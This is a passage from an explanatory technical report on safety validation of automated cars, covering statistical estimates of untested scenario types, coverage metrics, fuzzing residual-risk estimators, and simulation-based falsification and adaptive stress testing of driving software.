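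Virtual road testing replays recorded sensor data through new software. Companies already use it, and if they have validated the replay, they don't need a new fleet test after every software change. A new camera, or even a new mounting position, changes what the sensors record, so the old data may no longer apply. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert recordings into what different sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no public details of the method.

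Scenario-based testing runs selected situations on a track or in a simulator. One way to estimate the overall failure rate is to multiply how often each type of scenario occurs per hour by its simulated failure rate, then add the results. The total can be compared with the acceptance criterion if the tests cover the relevant scenarios and the car does not behave differently at parameter values between those tested. Betschinske and colleagues found no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage, and they cite work showing that behaviour does not always change smoothly between tested values.

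They conclude that no alternative can fully replace road testing, and that none of the ten approaches is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Even if the problems with scenario-based testing are solved, they expect engineers to still need some road data to check which scenarios occur. Continental would presumably have welcomed a more favourable result, which makes the conclusion more credible. ISO's 2019 specification allowed manufacturers to count simulated kilometres towards the required distance and to specify "an acceptable split" between road and simulator, but its formula includes no conversion between simulated and road kilometres.

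## Estimating what the tests have not yet found

The zero-failure rule uses only the number of failures in a test drive. The recordings also show what the car encountered, such as cut-ins, roadworks and loose dogs. If the last thousand encounters were all of familiar kinds, there is probably little left to discover, but if new kinds keep appearing, there is probably a lot. The Good-Turing formula, which came from wartime codebreaking, estimates how much remains.

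### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a team sorts 10,000 encounters into scenario types, and 12 of the types occur exactly once. The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that have not yet appeared. The Good-Turing estimate of it is the number of types seen once, f₁, divided by the number of encounters, n:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* credits the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The method works because the next encounter on the road is in much the same position as any recorded encounter compared with the other 9,999. Of the 10,000 recorded encounters, 12 are of a type that appears nowhere else in the record, so the next encounter has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being of a new type.

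The team can use the formula without knowing how many types exist, but the formula assumes that encounters are independent and come from the traffic customers will meet. Twelve is a small count, so a second recording of the same length could easily contain 7 or 18 such types.

A scenario discovery curve plots the number of different scenario types found against the number of encounters. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens. Its expected slope at any point is the missing mass. With a missing mass of 0.12 per cent, the team can expect one new type in roughly the next 830 encounters.

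A team that wants a statistical upper limit can freeze its catalogue of encounter types and then record new traffic. If the next 30,000 encounters all fit the catalogue, the zero-failure rule gives 95 per cent confidence that unlisted types make up at most 0.01 per cent of encounters.

### From unseen types to risk

An unseen type may be harmless. To get a rate of harm, the team has to multiply the missing mass by three other quantities:

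harm per km = encounters per km × missing mass × share hazardous × probability of harm

The share hazardous is the proportion of encounters with unseen types in which the car would behave hazardously. The last factor covers exposure, control and severity. Suppose the car has one encounter per kilometre and, as in the earlier example of false braking, one hazardous behaviour in a thousand injures somebody. If the car behaves hazardously in 1 per cent of encounters with unseen types, there is one injury per 83 million kilometres, slightly worse than that example's criterion of one per 100 million. If it behaves hazardously in all of them, there is one injury per 830,000 kilometres, even though the missing mass is the same.

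The same leave-one-out reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often the car will meet hazardous types not yet seen. The team re-creates the 12 types seen once and runs the car's software in them. If the car fails in one, the estimate is about one encounter in 10,000. If it fails in none, the estimate is zero, but the 95 per cent upper limit is still about three in 10,000. The criterion allows one hazardous behaviour per 100,000 encounters. To support that, the team would need about 300,000 encounters with no hazardous type among those seen once, as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

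Sorting encounters into types allows the recordings to come from other vehicles and remain useful when the software changes, but it doesn't reduce the amount of evidence needed. Severity needs to be considered separately, because an average from familiar traffic may understate the severity of rare events such as a car coming the wrong way down a motorway.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts encounters into types. If the only type is "driving", the missing mass is zero. If a type includes the exact speeds of everyone involved, each encounter is unique and the missing mass is 100 per cent. The hazardous share would have to change to compensate. When every encounter is unique, each observed failure counts as a hazardous type seen once, so the estimate becomes the ordinary failure rate per encounter.

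Making scenario types too broad is more dangerous than making them too narrow. If all pedestrian crossings form a single type, a crossing against low sun counts as already seen even if the team has never recorded one. Each type should be narrow enough that the car behaves similarly in every scenario it covers, but the team can't be sure of this before testing.

### Scenario types as coupons

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, estimate when a team can stop collecting data. They use the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to get at least one of every coupon, with scenario types as the coupons. Since nobody knows the unseen types, they add one hypothetical type with an assumed probability and scale down the probabilities of the others to make room. They then simulate random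 draws until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times. The stopping point is the number of draws that was enough in, say, 95 per cent of the repetitions.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the method to highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort three-second recordings of up to nine vehicles into categories. The table shows how many encounters are needed for 95 per cent certainty at different probabilities of the hypothetical type.

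| Study | Known types | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Hauer and colleagues, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| Hauer and colleagues, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, motorway | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
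| Roßberg and colleagues, motorway | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Roßberg and colleagues, motorway | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures follow from the zero-failure formula, −ln(0.05)/p, because the collector waits mainly for the hypothetical type when it is much rarer than all the others. The formula gives about 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000. The first two entries in the last column are 11 per cent higher than the formula gives, and a probability of 0.000009 would give those higher values.

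In their worked example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 encounters and 45 types. For 99 per cent certainty, a probability of 0.0001 requires 46,561 encounters, so the team may stop, but a probability of 0.00001 requires 512,982, so it must continue. Of the four distributions, only the one with six types comes from real driving data, and the other three are fictional.

The guarantee applies to each type separately. A thousand types that each occur once in a million encounters all fall below the 0.0001 threshold, yet together they make up one encounter in a thousand. The Good-Turing estimate would reflect this total, because about 48 of these types would appear exactly once in 50,000 encounters, giving a missing mass of about 0.1 per cent.

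Roßberg and colleagues had 9,841 recordings in their training set. That is enough for 64 categories at a probability of 0.001 but only a third of what 128 categories require, so whether the data are sufficient depends on how finely the network sorts them. Roßberg and colleagues see this as contradicting Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types hardly matters, but Hauer's 30-type catalogue behaves the same way because it also contains very rare types. Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable metric for choosing the number of categories.

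Their figures are approximate. They needed trillions of simulated collections to reach their target precision, but ran 100,000. They also balanced the dataset so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common. This helps a network learn, but the frequencies do not match those of motorway traffic, so the calculation would have to be repeated with real frequencies before it could support a claim about exposure.

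Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains, and none of these calculations can detect that kind of gap.

### What coverage metrics measure

A coverage metric checks data against a list. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) tested four such metrics on highD, treating 109,986 of the recorded vehicles in turn as the car under test. They searched for ten scenario categories, of which the most common was following a steadily moving vehicle (102,308 cases) and the least common was merging into an occupied lane (819 cases). They also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left".

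One metric counts how often each tag occurs with each category. Every combination occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100 per cent at that threshold. But the tags describe only the types, positions and movements of vehicles, not light or weather, so a dataset with no scenes in low sun could score just as well.

Another metric, the share of recorded time that belongs to at least one scenario, came to about 75 per cent. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise it to 100 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues point out that just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would cover all of the time but miss important details. False detections can also raise the score.

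One of the remaining two metrics measures whether a nearby vehicle appears in a scenario at all, and the other measures whether it appears for as long as it is nearby. The first reached 100 per cent only for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. Low scores on these metrics help engineers identify which vehicles their categories do not cover.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness, which is whether the data contain all the relevant details. *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier method that measures completeness from the estimated probability distributions of quantities that describe each driving activity. The method gave correct results on artificial data with known distributions. It can show whether a team has recorded enough braking to know how hard people brake, but it needs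 a list of activities to start from.

Industry has no accepted threshold for estimates of what testing has not yet found. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said they continually add recorded and generated scenarios to their collections but have no established way to tell when they have enough.

### When the search learns from its own results

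Software testers have used Good-Turing estimates for fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme compared a fuzzing campaign to a biologist's survey of species, with paths through the program as the species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reveals a new species. If a new vulnerability always shows up as a new species, this probability is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new vulnerability. After 100 hours of one campaign, the discovery probability was about 2 in 100 million.

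A greybox fuzzer observes which parts of the program an input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters them to generate more. The probability of discovering a given error therefore rises during the campaign, whereas the usual estimators assume that it stays fixed. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. Because of it, the estimators underestimate the remaining risk, and an engineer who relies on them stops testing too early.

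The same can happen with simulated driving. Suppose a search algorithm has spent most of 10,000 runs varying one near miss at a bend. If, say, 12 types have appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new type is 0.12 per cent. Then a run with an advertisement on the side of a bus produces a different near miss. The algorithm starts varying that one, and the next 500 runs reveal 20 new types, a rate of 4 per cent. The estimate was 33 times too low because it was based on runs made before the algorithm started varying the near miss with the bus.

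Böhme and colleagues propose two new classes of estimators that account for the changing probabilities. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, April 2026) addresses an error in the opposite direction. According to slides on this work from the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, the earlier estimator treats the parts of a program as independent, although a statement inside an "if" can run only when its condition holds. One input often reaches several new parts at once, and counting each separately makes discovery look more likely than it is. The median error of Lee and Böhme's estimator was a fifth of Good-Turing's. With a fixed stopping threshold, using Good-Turing would have made testing run seven times longer than necessary.

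These estimators are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for most real programs. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, identify the lack of benchmarks with known answers as the obstacle to checking related estimators of how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) instead estimates how likely a campaign is to produce a worse outcome than any so far. Extreme value analysis of near misses gives the same kind of estimate for cars.

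Neither Hauer and colleagues nor Roßberg and colleagues use the corrected estimators. They don't need to, because recorded traffic doesn't change in response to what a team finds. Applying the estimators to an adaptive search over driving scenarios would raise two further difficulties. First, a fuzzer can directly record which part of a program it has reached, but scenario types depend on how engineers sort scenarios, and a car can fail for the first time in a type that already counts as seen. The discovery probability would then no longer be an upper limit. Second, even a correct estimate would only give the chance that the next simulated run is of a new type. That helps in deciding when to stop searching, but the residual risk depends on what the car next encounters on the road.

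### Many rare hazards

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that rare hazards may be so numerous that together they account for most of the risk, even though each one is negligible. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. If he is right, a manufacturer cannot reach acceptable safety just by driving, recording failures and fixing them one at a time.

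Suppose ten hazards each cause a failure once in 10 million kilometres, and 100,000 others each cause one once in 10 billion kilometres. Together, the ten common hazards cause one failure per million kilometres, and the rare ones cause one per 100,000 kilometres. A test of 10 million kilometres would produce 110 failures on average, 100 of them from rare hazards. Fixing the cause of every failure seen in the test would remove about six of the ten common hazards but only a thousandth of the rare ones, and the failure rate would fall by about 6 per cent. Finding and fixing half of the rare hazards would take about 7 billion kilometres of testing.

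The problem would be visible in the test record, where about 104 of the causes would have appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate from these is one further failure per 96,000 kilometres, which matches the true rate after the fixes. If most failures came from causes seen many times, fixing those causes would greatly reduce the failure rate.

The reply to Koopman's argument is that a manufacturer can put an upper limit on the risk without listing every cause of hazardous behaviour. In the procedure that Betschinske and colleagues derive from ISO 21448, the tester counts every occurrence of one hazardous behaviour, such as unintended braking, regardless of its cause. There are fairly few such behaviours, even when their causes are too numerous to list. Thirty million representative kilometres without unintended braking support the same upper limit whether the remaining risk comes from one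 cause or from 100,000.

The reply holds for measuring the risk but not for reducing it. If a car fails the test because of a heavy tail, the manufacturer needs measures that work against unfamiliar causes, such as lowering the speed or recognising unusual situations. The reply also holds only if the tests are representative, and replaying a catalogue of known scenarios does not meet that condition.

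### Hazards that the scenario format leaves out

The review by Birkemeyer and colleagues shows how much the usual sources of simulated scenarios omit. Their search found 892 articles, or 779 after they removed duplicates. They excluded 21 on formal grounds and most of the rest because of their content, which left the 159 mentioned earlier.

No technique met both requirements drawn from ISO 21448: covering the operational design domain and misuse, and shrinking the set of unknown hazardous scenarios. The first requirement also includes situations just outside the domain, because the car has to detect when it reaches its limits.

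| Technique | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Realistic scenarios | Limited by what the recordings contain |
| Optimisation | Aims directly at hazardous behaviour | Can get stuck near one failure |
| Systematic combination of elements | Explores the whole space | Doesn't aim at hazards, and may be unrealistic |
| Expert design | Can include anything an expert thinks of | Doesn't scale |

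Random generation was too rare in the literature to assess. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend combining techniques and call for a metric for evaluating a set of scenarios regardless of how the set was generated.

One study tested generators for completeness by looking for ordinary things they could not produce. Every automated approach that covered roads, signs, temporary changes, traffic and weather was missing something, with examples including gravel, yellow lane markings, a broken bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. The researchers think a more limited operational design domain could be covered completely. They identified the missing items from their own knowledge, so the list contains only things that people already know about.

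Simulation can reveal an unknown hazard only if the scenario format can describe it. Suppose the pedestrian detector fails when the sun is 7 degrees above the horizon and someone in a dark coat crosses from the left. The team doesn't know this, but its scenario format has settings for the sun, the clothing and the direction. Random sampling or a search algorithm can therefore find the failure, and Good-Turing reasoning can help to estimate how much of this kind of hazard remains undiscovered. But if the format cannot describe a sheet of ice sliding off a lorry's roof, no number of runs will produce one.

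More simulation therefore reduces only part of the missing mass. If 0.05 per cent of real encounters contain something the format cannot represent, that share stays at 0.05 per cent after ten million runs, even when the simulator has stopped producing anything new. The team can estimate the share by trying to rebuild a random sample of recorded encounters in the simulator and counting those that lose a detail that could affect the car. If 5 out of 10,000 do, the estimate is 0.05 per cent.

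This check works only if the recordings preserve the detail and someone notices that it is missing. The recordings that Roßberg and colleagues used contain positions and speeds, so ice and glare cannot appear in them. Their network also assigns every recording, even one of an entirely new manoeuvre, to the nearest existing category unless engineers limit how far a recording may lie from that category.

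## Searching for failures in simulated driving

Even when a scenario format can describe a hazard, testers have to find the settings that produce it. One street scene with 16 settings can have billions of combinations, far more than a simulator can run. A falsification algorithm therefore uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. This requires a score that distinguishes near misses from runs with a wide safety margin.

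### Scoring a run

The score starts from a requirement that a computer can check. Researchers often write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its operators include "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), each of which can apply to a set period. The requirement that a car stay more than 1 metre from a pedestrian throughout a run of T seconds becomes

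G[0,T] (d(t) > 1)

where d(t) is the distance between them in metres.

A plain true or false would give the algorithm little to work with, because a car that stops 10 metres short and one that stops 1.1 metres short both pass. The robustness score measures the margin instead. At any one moment, the score of d(t) > 1 is d(t) − 1. "Not" reverses the sign of a score, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over the period and "eventually" the highest. The score of the whole requirement, ρ, is therefore the smallest margin in the run:

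ρ = min (d(t) − 1) over 0 ≤ t ≤ T

A run satisfies the requirement if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. A theorem in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) guarantees this for any formula in the language, though a score of exactly zero is inconclusive. According to *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017), research on falsification by optimisation began with scores of this kind.

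Testers can also describe the outcome they are looking for, which reverses the meaning of the score's sign. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) uses the formula F[0,T] (1 − ttc > 0), which means that the time to collision (ttc) drops below one second at some point in the run. If the shortest time to collision is 0.4 seconds, the score is 0.6, and the positive sign means the simulation has produced the dangerous event.

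### A pedestrian crossing with three settings

Suppose a pedestrian starts 3 metres to the side of a car's path, walks into it and stops there. The car ignores people outside its path and brakes at 7 m/s² as soon as someone enters it. The algorithm can vary the car's starting distance from the crossing (s), the car's speed (v) and the pedestrian's speed (w). *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) varied the same three settings, among others, over ranges of about 26 to 44 metres for s, 8 to 14 m/s for v and 0 to 2 m/s for w.

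The pedestrian reaches the path after 3/w seconds. By then the car has covered 3v/w metres, and it needs another v²/14 metres to stop. If it stops in time, the remaining distance is s − 3v/w − v²/14 metres, and the score is that distance minus 1.

| Run | s (m) | v (m/s) | w (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 11 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 | Starting point |
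| 2 | 38 | 11 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6.4 | Discard, go back to run 1 |
| 3 | 35 | 11 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 | Keep |
| 4 | 33 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 | Violation found |
| 5 | 33 | 12 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.0 | Collision at 23 km/h |

An optimiser that accepts only improvements can get stuck at settings where every small change raises the score, even when a violation exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common alternative, sometimes accepts a worse run, but does so less often as the search goes on.

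The search can stop at run 4. If it continues, it cannot find a lower score after run 5, because a distance cannot fall below zero and every collision scores −1. A tester who wants to find the fastest collisions has to include the impact speed in the score. The formula also determines what counts as a failure. If the pedestrian walks at only 0.7 m/s in the setting of run 1, the front of the car passes 0.8 metres away before the pedestrian reaches its path. The score is again −0.2, which counts as a failure, though many engineers would call that ordinary driving.

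### Looking for the most likely crash

A falsification algorithm of this kind searches for any scenario that lowers the score, even an unlikely one such as a pedestrian sprinting at the car. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure under a model of traffic and sensor noise. Researchers first used it on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent controls the car's surroundings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to collect as much reward as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each time step, the agent set six numbers for each pedestrian: two for acceleration and four for errors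 in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The driving algorithm was a simple set of rules that ignored anyone not yet in the road. Koren and colleagues knowingly used an unsafe algorithm because they wanted to test the search rather than the car.

The agent received a reward of 0 for a collision. If a run ended without one, the agent lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. At every step before the end, it also lost log(1 + M) points, where M measures how far the action was from average behaviour, in units comparable to standard deviations. The agent's first priority was therefore to cause a collision, and its second was to do so with actions as close to average as possible.

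Koren and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the promising branches. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the actions. Both found collisions in all three scenarios, which differed in how far the pedestrians started from the middle of the car's lane. A reward closer to zero means the behaviour is less unusual.

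| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The paper reports that deep learning needed less than 1 per cent of the steps that tree search took. That holds for the first and third scenarios, but in the second the figure is 43 per cent. The tree search totals are also the average of 100 runs multiplied by 100, to allow for the repetitions needed for confidence in the result. In the second scenario, a single tree search reached a collision after about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than deep learning needed to finish. Deep learning's advantage in reward is better supported.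 Part of it comes from small amounts of sensor noise that tree search failed to remove, but deep learning still scores better in all three scenarios when the noise is set to zero.

A higher reward does not always mean a more probable failure. In the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues used as their model, log-probability falls with the square of M. A run with one action at M = 3 and two average actions receives a total penalty of log 4, or about 1.4, while a run with three actions at M = 1 receives 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The first run earns the higher reward, although it is about 20 times less likely under the model. In 2020, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer recommended in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* a penalty proportional to the log-probability, which would remove this discrepancy.

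The pedestrian model itself matters more. Koren and colleagues chose typical accelerations that would make the pedestrians cross the road with a little sideways movement, and left a more realistic model to future work. The "most likely" failure is therefore the most likely one only under this artificial model of pedestrians.

It may not be feasible to build a suitable model for motorway traffic, where drivers react to one another. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) instead used a classifier trained on people's judgements of which moments were dangerous. They tested a learned driving policy among 40 simulated vehicles. In one of two starting situations, the tested car responded improperly in a median of 32 per cent of moments, compared with 21 per cent when the search was guided by the distance to the car ahead. These failures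 involve worse driving, but the method does not select for likely ones.

### Twenty-five crashes of the same type

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision in two of their three scenarios, so those results gave an engineer nothing to improve. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) examined this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They defined a failure as the leading car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the car behind it.

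The plain method returned 25 failures. In all of them, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to it. Corso and colleagues added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found, and ran the search for the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Plain reward | With bonus for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
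| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Car follows another car too closely | 0 | 6 |

To deal with unavoidable crashes, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. The rules define a minimum safe distance and the proper response when the actual distance is smaller. In a separate experiment with one pedestrian, the agent earned full reward only if the car had responded improperly for part of the run. The car was usually not at fault when the agent was trained with the plain reward. With the new reward, the car drove improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and for more than a quarter of the run in most of them.

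The verdict depends on the parameters. Corso and colleagues assumed braking at 0.7 g and no reaction time, because the simulated car had no delay. At 11.1 m/s, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is then 9.0 metres. A reaction time of half a second would raise it to 15.5 metres, and the car would have to brake earlier to comply with the rules.

Filtering by blame can also discard failures that matter under ISO 21448. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) argue that an automated car should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and they count failing to do so as a functional insufficiency. A child who runs into the road breaks the rules, but a manufacturer still has to consider whether the car should have slowed down earlier. The bonus for different paths does not have this drawback.

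### From a misread picture to a collision

The driving rules that Koren and Corso tested received positions and speeds as numbers. A camera-based car receives images, and a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible versions, too many to search exhaustively. A misread image also does not always make the car behave hazardously.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the search into two parts. They modelled an emergency braking system with a radar that reached 30 metres and an image classifier for obstacles farther away. In the first part, they simulated the system with a hypothetical classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. At some combinations of speed and distance, the car was safe with the first classifier but crashed with the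 second. These combinations formed a "region of uncertainty", the only conditions in which the real classifier's output could determine whether the car crashed.

They then looked for pictures that the real classifier would misread at those distances. They varied the sideways position of a car on a desert road, its distance and the brightness, rather than changing individual pixels. From 1,000 such pictures they interpolated a map of where the classifier was likely to miss the car, then ran the complete system on those cases. The results below are for AlexNet, an early image-recognition network.

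| Speed (mph) | Distance to stationary car (m) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | No collision |

Dreossi and colleagues checked that the misreading caused the crash by moving the stationary car sideways to a place where the map predicted AlexNet would recognise it. At the same speed and distance, the score in the second case rose from −23.86 to 9.09. They also found a picture that another network, Inception-v3, misread, in which the obstacle was only 4.9 metres away. The error had no effect because the system relied on radar at that distance.

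Dreossi and colleagues repeated part of the work in a driving simulator, using a network trained to recognise cows. The network classified 95 per cent of the held-out test pictures correctly. Most of the misclassified pictures they tried in the simulator led the car to hit the cow.

The final simulation can rule out false alarms, but it cannot find misclassifications that the earlier steps missed. The interpolated map differed from AlexNet on 9 per cent of 300 random pictures and from Inception-v3 on 17 per cent. The always-wrong classifier may also not be the worst case. If a car's tracking software restarts whenever an object disappears and returns, a detector that detects the object intermittently could do more harm than one that never detects it. In that case, the region of uncertainty would be too small.

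### Searching with the detector in the loop

In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) kept the detector inside the simulation throughout. A graphics engine drew what the camera would see, the neural network SqueezeDet looked for cars and people, and a simple controller braked or steered. The car's movement then changed the next picture. In their scene, a pedestrian steps out between vehicles on a one-way street, crosses in front of the car and turns back.

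The scene had 13 settings, each with a fixed list of values, such as the colours of five vehicles, the pedestrian's clothes and whether there was fog. The starting positions of two vehicles and the pedestrian's speed were continuous. With four values for each of these, the scene had 31.25 billion combinations. Tuncali and colleagues began with a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of values from two different settings occurs at least once. They needed 47 tests to cover all 2,562 pairs.

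They then compared three strategies, running 20 trials of 200 simulations for each. The first chose all the settings at random. The second ran the 47 tests, then used the other 153 simulations to try random continuous settings around the most promising ones. The third also began with the 47 tests but used simulated annealing for the rest. Because the simple controller crashed easily, they searched for rarer outcomes: near misses and collisions at very low speed, which mark the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. On average, the annealing strategy came closest to this boundary and the fully random strategy stayed furthest from it. Tuncali and colleagues plotted the scores but did not count failures, so the experiment shows which method gets closest to the boundary but not which finds the most crashes.

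One example shows why the closed loop matters. In a test from the covering array, SqueezeDet repeatedly failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. Annealing then changed only the positions and speeds, keeping the same colours and vehicle models, until the same weakness caused a rear-end collision.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) added lidar and radar to a controller that previously had only a camera. It also set requirements for individual components. For instance, the car must classify another road user correctly within one second of the lidar being able to detect it. An algorithm can then search for runs that violate both a sensor requirement and the vehicle requirement. Such runs are valuable for a SOTIF analysis because they link the functional insufficiency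 to the hazardous behaviour.

### What newer driving software changes

All these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used small networks or simple rules, so their failures are not evidence about a car on sale today. Researchers still refer to the approach. For example, *SafePlanner* (2026), a paper on testing the planning software of automated cars, cites the 2018 work of Tuncali and colleagues.

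A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic can generate simulated traffic without a hand-written model. It starts with random paths and removes the noise in small steps until they resemble real driving. A tester can push each step towards a collision, but the stronger the push, the further the traffic departs from the recordings and the more contrived it becomes. Such a model can replace the artificial pedestrians of Koren and colleagues, but it has few examples of rare manoeuvres to learn from. A language model can add variety by turning accident reports into scenarios. A plausible scenario from either kind of model does not show how often the event happens on real roads.

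Some cars use an end-to-end network, which turns camera images into steering and braking commands without a separate detection step. Dreossi and colleagues' method starts by replacing the detector with a perfect one, which is impossible here because there is no separate detector. Falsification over scenario settings still works, because the score is calculated only from the movements of the car and the pedestrian. But every run depends on the quality of the simulated images.

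### What a found failure proves

Run 4 in the worked example disproves the claim that the car always stays more than 1 metre from the pedestrian. A road or track test may still have to confirm the failure in the real car.

A failure can also lead to a repair. In Koren and colleagues' second scenario, the car hit a pedestrian who did nothing unusual, because it checked for people only once they were in the road. The researchers suggested making the car look beyond the kerb as well. The team must repeat its other tests after such a change, because a car that reacts to people on the pavement may brake unnecessarily for someone waiting for a bus.

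Koren and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing that adaptive stress testing can bound the risk by finding the most likely failure, since all others are at most as likely. This holds only if the algorithm has found the most likely failure, and they acknowledge that it can settle on a local optimum instead. Even a perfect search would bound the probability of each failure but not their total probability, which could still be high if there are as many rare hazards as Koopman argues.

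### When the search finds nothing

A detector might miss a pedestrian in a dark coat when the sun is 7 degrees above the horizon. If the failure occurs only within a 1-degree band of a 60-degree range of sun elevation, with one of five coats and one of two walking directions, it occupies 1/600 of the parameter space. In that case, 200 uniformly random runs have a 72 per cent chance of never triggering it.

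An optimiser may do no better. While the sun is outside the band, the detector detects the pedestrian and the car stops at the usual distance. The score is therefore the same at 20 degrees as at 8, and doesn't guide the search towards 7. Including the detector's confidence in the score can help, but only if the confidence drops before the detector fails.

One six-hundredth is also not the probability of failure on the road. Without an exposure distribution, neither the size of the searched space nor the number of runs bounds that probability.

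A search with a proven guarantee of coverage can support a firmer conclusion. In the worked example, with the car's speed fixed at 11 m/s and its starting distance at 35 metres, a search could test pedestrian speeds from 1.5 to 2.0 m/s in steps of 0.1. By the formula, the score changes by at most 14.7 for each m/s in this range. Every untested speed is within 0.05 m/s of a tested one, so its score can be at most about 0.7 below the tested speed's score. The lowest tested score is 3.4, so the six runs prove that no pedestrian speed in the range violates the requirement. If such a proof covered 99.9 per cent of real crossings, at most 0.1 per cent could violate the requirement, assuming the simulator was accurate.

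The proof depends on knowing how fast the score can change, which is usually unknown for a neural network that processes images. Dreossi and colleagues found one image that Inception-v3 misclassified in the middle of a cluster that it classified correctly. The number of runs also grows quickly, from a million for three settings with 100 values each to 10³² for 16 such settings. Dreossi and colleagues write that one cannot expect to prove correctness for systems like those they tested.

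The covering array of Tuncali and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. If none of the 47 tests had failed, this would have proved that no pair of listed values is enough by itself to cause a failure. But fog, a white vehicle and white clothing form a triple, and 47 tests can contain at most 26,320 of the scene's 55,080 triples, less than half. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs accounted for more than 90 per cent of software failures. Those studies concerned software in general and do not show that failures in image-recognition networks come from equally small combinations.

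### Effort, planted faults and falling discovery rates

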